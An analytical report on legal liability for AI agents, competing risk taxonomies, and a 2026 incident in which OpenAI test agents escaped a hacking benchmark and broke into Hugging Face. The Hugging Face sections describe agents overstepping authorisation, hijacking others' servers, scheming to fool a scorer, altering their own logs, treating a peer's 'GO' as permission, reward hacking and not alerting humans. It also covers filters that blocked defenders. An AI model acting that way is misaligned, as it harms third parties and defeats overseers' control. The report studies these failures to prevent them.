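In the hacking tests that went wrong at Anthropic, staff lacked the knowledge required for the British offence more than the intent. They meant the models to break into computers, and the offence doesn't require a person to have a particular computer in mind, but they believed every target was part of the exercise. In the Medicare portal case, OpenAI's staff lacked even the intent, because they had asked only for figures on medicine spending.

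The Computer Misuse Act has an offence for people who recklessly damage a system, but it applies only if they know that what they are doing to the computer is unauthorised.

That defence is harder to rely on as the number of runs grows. Suppose a developer knows from past incidents that one run in 100 million ends in a break-in, and then starts a billion runs with no new precautions. It should expect ten break-ins, and the chance of none is less than one in 20,000. English courts can infer that a person intended a result if the person knew it was virtually certain. It is harder to say whether they would infer intent if the developer knew to expect about ten victims but couldn't have named any of them.

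Legislators could avoid it by creating an offence of failing to prevent an agent's intrusion, with a defence for developers who had taken reasonable precautions. The UK already has an offence of this kind for large organisations whose staff or other associates commit fraud for the organisation's benefit. The main objection is that such an offence might discourage developers from looking for unnoticed break-ins. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own logs, and it would be a bad result if the law made searching riskier for a developer than not searching.

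### Who is responsible?

Civil claims for compensation don't usually depend on criminal intent, so most of the argument there is about which company should pay.

One view is that the developer is responsible, because it trained the model and only it can correct it. The EU's new product liability rules take a similar approach. They apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, treat software as a product and don't require the victim to prove negligence. But they cover injury, property damage and the loss of private data files, so a company that loses only confidential documents would have to rely on other laws.

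Under a second view, the deployer, the company that puts the agent to work, is responsible because it chooses the agent's permissions and profits from the result. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that, in effect, the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case concerned bad advice, but the reasoning applies even better to an agent that can issue the refund itself.

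Others would make the agent liable. The European Parliament suggested a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots in 2017, and critics objected that it would let manufacturers escape liability. An agent has no money, so a victim who won in court would get nothing unless someone were required to insure it. California, by contrast, has since January 2026 had a law, AB 316, that bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that someone else was at fault or that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

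Dividing responsibility according to control seems fairest. OpenAI alone controlled the agent that entered the Medicare portal, so only the portal's operator might share the blame, perhaps for leaving a flaw open. With the mailbox agent, the developer should answer for a model that uses passwords it finds, and the business that deployed it should answer for leaving a colleague's password within its reach. But the client whose files the agent opened may then have to sue both companies and wait while they argue about percentages. A court could let the client recover everything from either company and leave the two to settle their shares.

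### One scheme or several?

EchoLeak illustrates the case for a single classification scheme. It is Agent Goal Hijack on one OWASP list and prompt injection or information disclosure on the other. It would fall under Exfiltration in ATLAS and under privacy in NIST's taxonomy. In its official record, it is classified as an injection flaw and has two different scores. Incident counts from these sources therefore can't simply be added together.

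Two OWASP lists differ on where manipulation of an agent's goals belongs. The AIVSS project lists ten agent risks in descending order of severity, as experts see it, and puts goal manipulation last, while the Top 10 for agents puts goal hijacking first.

Matching entries across schemes also takes work. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to the controls in 25 frameworks. That makes up to 1,275 pairs to check, and some need rechecking whenever a list or law is updated.

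The argument for having several schemes is that their users make different decisions. A developer launching a product needs a short list of common mistakes, and a security team tracking an intruder needs to know what the intruder is likely to do next. Engineers with a thousand flaws to fix want a severity score, even a rough one. A regulator needs a threshold and a deadline that will hold up in court. A scheme detailed enough for all of them would be too long for the developer and too vague for the regulator. Engineers, who already complain about how long CVSS takes, would probably be the first to abandon it.

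The disagreement concerns labels more than facts. Companies could share one form for recording incidents and keep separate lists for using the records. The form would need to record who intended the harm, how it happened, what somebody lost and who controlled the agent. For the agent that logged in with a colleague's password, the entries would be "nobody", "a found password", "confidentiality of a client's contract" and "the business that deployed it". A reader could then work out that the case belongs under Rogue Agents at OWASP and nowhere in ATLAS, and that it gets no CVSS score because the software had no flaw. The reader could also see that the client may have to report it under the GDPR if the contract contains personal data.

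## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 as a test of the categories

The Hugging Face intrusion would be hard to record on a form with fields for intent, method, loss and control. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took private data, went against their instructions and ran programs on machines that belonged to others, so one event included three of the four kinds of threat. Experts also disagree about whether to blame poor security, misaligned models or a risky test.

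### From a hacking test to a break-in

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent has to exploit one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI left out the filters that normally block hacking requests to find the limit of what the models could do.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the intrusion for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

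The benchmark's creators estimate that nobody can exploit 30% to 40% of the target programs through the specified flaw, so many of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. The test environment's isolation failed, and from July 8 agents that should have worked alone traded advice on an improvised message board. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from the unsolved 198, which made an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which took place mainly between July 11 and 13.

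Hugging Face noticed the intruders and locked them out, then disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It connected the attack to its test on July 20 and announced its involvement on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI published its full report on August 26, the same day as the one by Wijk and colleagues.

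### What the agents took

The agents downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data, along with credentials for Hugging Face's live systems. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, repeats the company's finding that the agents opened only five customer datasets. All five seemed to be connected to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a related benchmark.

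According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. In another case, an agent encrypted a 16-megabyte private archive before putting it in a public dataset, so a stranger could download the file but not read it.

This was data theft, even though the data went mostly to a program whose run ended within days. Hugging Face still lost control of the data and had to respond as it would to a human thief. It replaced the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

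The term "data theft" also understates the intrusion. The agents took only five datasets and four repositories, but they had administrator-level control over parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and could have done much more. They also altered a private code repository, which is a breach of integrity, though the change never reached any product.

Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that most of the agents joined the attack to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, an unusual motive for a theft. The agents already knew how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag, and the attack gained the agents nothing. Hugging Face had a different explanation, concluding from its logs that the agents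 wanted the solutions to the test.

### Agents that gave each other permission

No person directed the attack, and the agents had plenty of evidence that it wasn't allowed. Their instructions limited them to the specified flaw. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and another wrote that "The user only authorizes target server". They attacked anyway, so this was misalignment rather than error.

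Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack, more than 90% joined in. A few refused, including one that called the hacking "clearly unethical". Others set odd limits. One agent asked the group about emailing a dataset's owner, from a machine the agents had already broken into, to request access. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get information or access.

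No agent alerted a human. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that even considered it.

OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If there were 20,000, 3.5% took part in the attack. Most of the others never found the board, which makes that low figure less reassuring. The participation rate among agents that did find it is a better guide to what these models do when they meet others that are already misbehaving.

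"Rogue" describes a single agent better than it describes a group of agents. One agent stopped because its instructions didn't cover Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. If an outsider had posted the message, it would have been a prompt injection and the agent would have been hijacked.

For OpenAI, the whole group was rogue, since no outsider took part. But the agent that received the "GO" accepted permission from a source that had no authority to give it, much as a mailbox agent does when it obeys a stranger's email. An investigator who recorded the incident only as "rogue" would miss this similarity. OpenAI says it is building training exercises that teach its models to distrust such unauthorized instructions.

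The label is also of little use to Hugging Face, which had to close the same holes whoever was behind the attack.

### Other people's machines

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also took over a machine rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. Axios' *Scoop* quotes Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, as saying that Modal's own platform "was not compromised in any way". The customer had protected the machine poorly, but the agents still had no permission to use it. By late July, OpenAI had found that the agents had used accounts on four services, one to relay traffic and another to store data.

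All of this meets the definition of compute hijacking. The label matters because a report on Hugging Face's stolen data could leave out victims such as the Modal customer, who lost control of a machine even if the agents took nothing from it.

In other ways the case is very different from LLMjacking or cryptocurrency mining. None of the companies has reported a large bill. The agents used these machines mostly for their position on the internet and only secondarily for computing power. A spending cap, which works well against stolen keys, would probably not have detected them.

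OpenAI also lost some of its own computing power. It had given each agent a budget for one task, and many agents used part of theirs on the group's projects. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. ROME similarly used its training chips for mining.

### Where harmful advice comes in

The agents worked out the attack on Hugging Face and carried it out themselves, without anyone asking a chatbot how to do it. A test of how models answer dangerous questions would therefore have been a poor guide to the attack. The agents also posted attack code for one another on a board, but these posts were not harmful outputs, because a harmful output helps a person do harm and no person was using the board. The posts could become harmful outputs if OpenAI published them in full.

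Content safeguards still mattered. OpenAI says its usual filters would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as high-risk. They would probably have stopped the agents during the assigned task, well before any break-in. But they would also have defeated the purpose of the test, which was to measure how well the models could hack.

### The filters that blocked the defenders

Hugging Face then wanted AI models to help reconstruct what the intruders had done from a log of more than 17,000 of their actions. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried leading commercial models, which run on their developers' machines. The developers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands.

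The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours, when it would normally take days. Running the model in-house also kept the attack data, and the stolen credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

Filters have trouble distinguishing investigators from intruders, as they do with other requests about hacking. In this case, the attacking agents ran without the filters, so the filters affected only the defenders.

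Hugging Face said this isn't an argument against safeguards on commercial models, which may still stop many less capable criminals. The company's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in the matter. It didn't name the models that refused or say how many requests they blocked, so we can't tell from this case how common the problem is. But such refusals are plausible, since Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block some harmless requests about hacking.

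Developers can reduce the problem by checking who is asking. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives approved defenders more use of its models for security work. This works more like an access control than a filter because it depends on the user's identity. But a hospital that has just found an intruder in its network can't wait for a developer to approve its application.

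Hugging Face therefore advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. That is good advice for a technology company, but a small business may not have the hardware or the staff. The advice also depends on such models remaining legal. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported in July that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. A ban that covered GLM-5.2 would have taken away Hugging Face's fallback, while criminals could have kept using copies they had already downloaded.

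The independent investigators, Wijk and colleagues, used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, though it was one of the two models that had carried out the attack. OpenAI gave them free use of it, and they used about $400,000 worth. The model made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Their counts of agents and motives are therefore approximate.

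A company shouldn't rely on other companies' content safeguards to protect it. It can't control whether an attacker's model has them, and they may hinder its own response after an attack. Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses AI to sort through security alerts, caught the intruders.

### A security failure

Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* quotes several experts who mainly see a failure of ordinary security. Stephen Casper of Harvard said the test appeared to be "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored". Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, thought OpenAI should have cut the test environment off from the outside world.

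OpenAI's own report gives them a lot of support. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes two missed chances. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI did not link its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face until July 20, nine days after they first ran code there.

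If this explanation is right, prevention is mostly familiar security work. Developers should seal off their test networks, give agents less access and act on alarms. Hugging Face also had flaws of its own to fix. These measures have the advantage that nobody needs to understand why the agents acted as they did. A properly sealed test network would have protected Hugging Face however badly the model behaved.

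But the agents found several flaws that nobody had known about, which makes the failure harder to call ordinary. OpenAI had tested the environment, and it now warns defenders not to assume that any single control will hold. If a developer's models keep trying to get out, containing them depends on its engineers making no mistakes.

### A failure of alignment

Part of the dispute about misalignment is over what "rogue" means rather than over the facts. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent had "not gone rogue", because it did what OpenAI had asked, although it cheated in the process. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the word is fair if it means behaviour far outside what the developer intended.

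Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge said in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) that the models never departed from their assigned goal and that he saw no sign they had tried to mislead their users. He said this on July 22, before anyone outside OpenAI had studied the agents' reasoning.

The later evidence only partly supports his view. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. They almost always wanted to deceive the automated scorer, and very rarely a person. But some agents did drift from their assigned goal. Without being asked, they gave up their own chance of passing to help what they called the "collective".

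Training probably contributed. OpenAI found that cheating and probing of the test environment had increased during a training run that produced the internal model, and that the agents had sometimes been rewarded for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, copied it and earned a high score.

On this view, OpenAI has to change what it rewards. OpenAI says it is now training models to recognise when a task is impossible and stop, and to stay within their permissions even when other agents urge them to exceed them. Such training would also protect customers, whose agents need the internet and so can't work in a sealed network. But good behaviour in tests can't prove that the training has worked.

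### A foreseeable result of the test

OpenAI asked persistent models to hack, gave them tasks that may have been impossible and removed their usual safeguards. Some critics think this made a break-in predictable. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes one of them, Cools: "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University stressed the agents' independence, saying that the system "did this hack all by itself". Both can be true, because the agents chose their target under conditions that people had set.

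California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, his office argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI ran models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without enough supervision. No court has tested that argument. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings of a breakaway hacking incident. A non-profit has also sued OpenAI, which calls that case "completely without merit", according to Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*.

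Schneier compares the intrusion to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread out of control across the early internet in 1988. The comparison fits the carelessness well but the intent less well, since Morris released his program deliberately and OpenAI meant its test to stay contained.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from OpenAI's later experiments. When its researchers repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold, though not to zero.

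Yet developers have good reasons to test models without filters. Saxe called OpenAI's test "totally normal". A developer that never measures what a model can do won't know which safeguards it needs, and a criminal who gets past the filters would discover the model's abilities before the developer does.

It was defensible for OpenAI to leave filters out of this hacking test, because a filter that blocks hacking would change the result. Leaving out monitors was much less defensible, since they can read what the agents are doing without changing the result. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it didn't run them on this test. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

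### What would have protected Hugging Face?

The three explanations cover different parts of the event. Misalignment explains why the agents looked for a way out, and weak security explains how they found one. The design of the test explains why so many of them were looking at once and why nobody was watching. OpenAI accepts much of each explanation, and prevention has to address all three.

| Measure | Likely effect in July 2026 | Main drawback |
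|---|---|---|
| A test network with no route to the outside | Hugging Face stays safe, though the agents may still cheat | One mistake in the setup can undo it, and some tasks need the internet |
| Training agents to stop when a task is impossible | Far fewer agents look for a way round | Nobody can be sure it works in new situations |
| Removing impossible tasks from the test | Less reason to cheat | It is hard to prove that a task is impossible |
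| A monitor that stops the run automatically | The attack ends early, perhaps before it reaches Hugging Face | False alarms interrupt expensive research |
| Keeping the hacking filters on | Probably no attack | No useful measurement either |

A developer should start with the sealed network and the automatic stop, because it can set them up quickly and check whether they work. Better training takes longer, but it is the only measure in the table that would still help once a customer gives the agent a mailbox and a web browser.

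The automatic stop matters as much as the monitor. After the intrusion, OpenAI told its staff to pause a run if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a severe alarm was false. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes a September 20 incident from the state's complaint, in which an agent allegedly escaped its test environment during training and reached an outside chatbot. The complaint says OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before a person stepped in.
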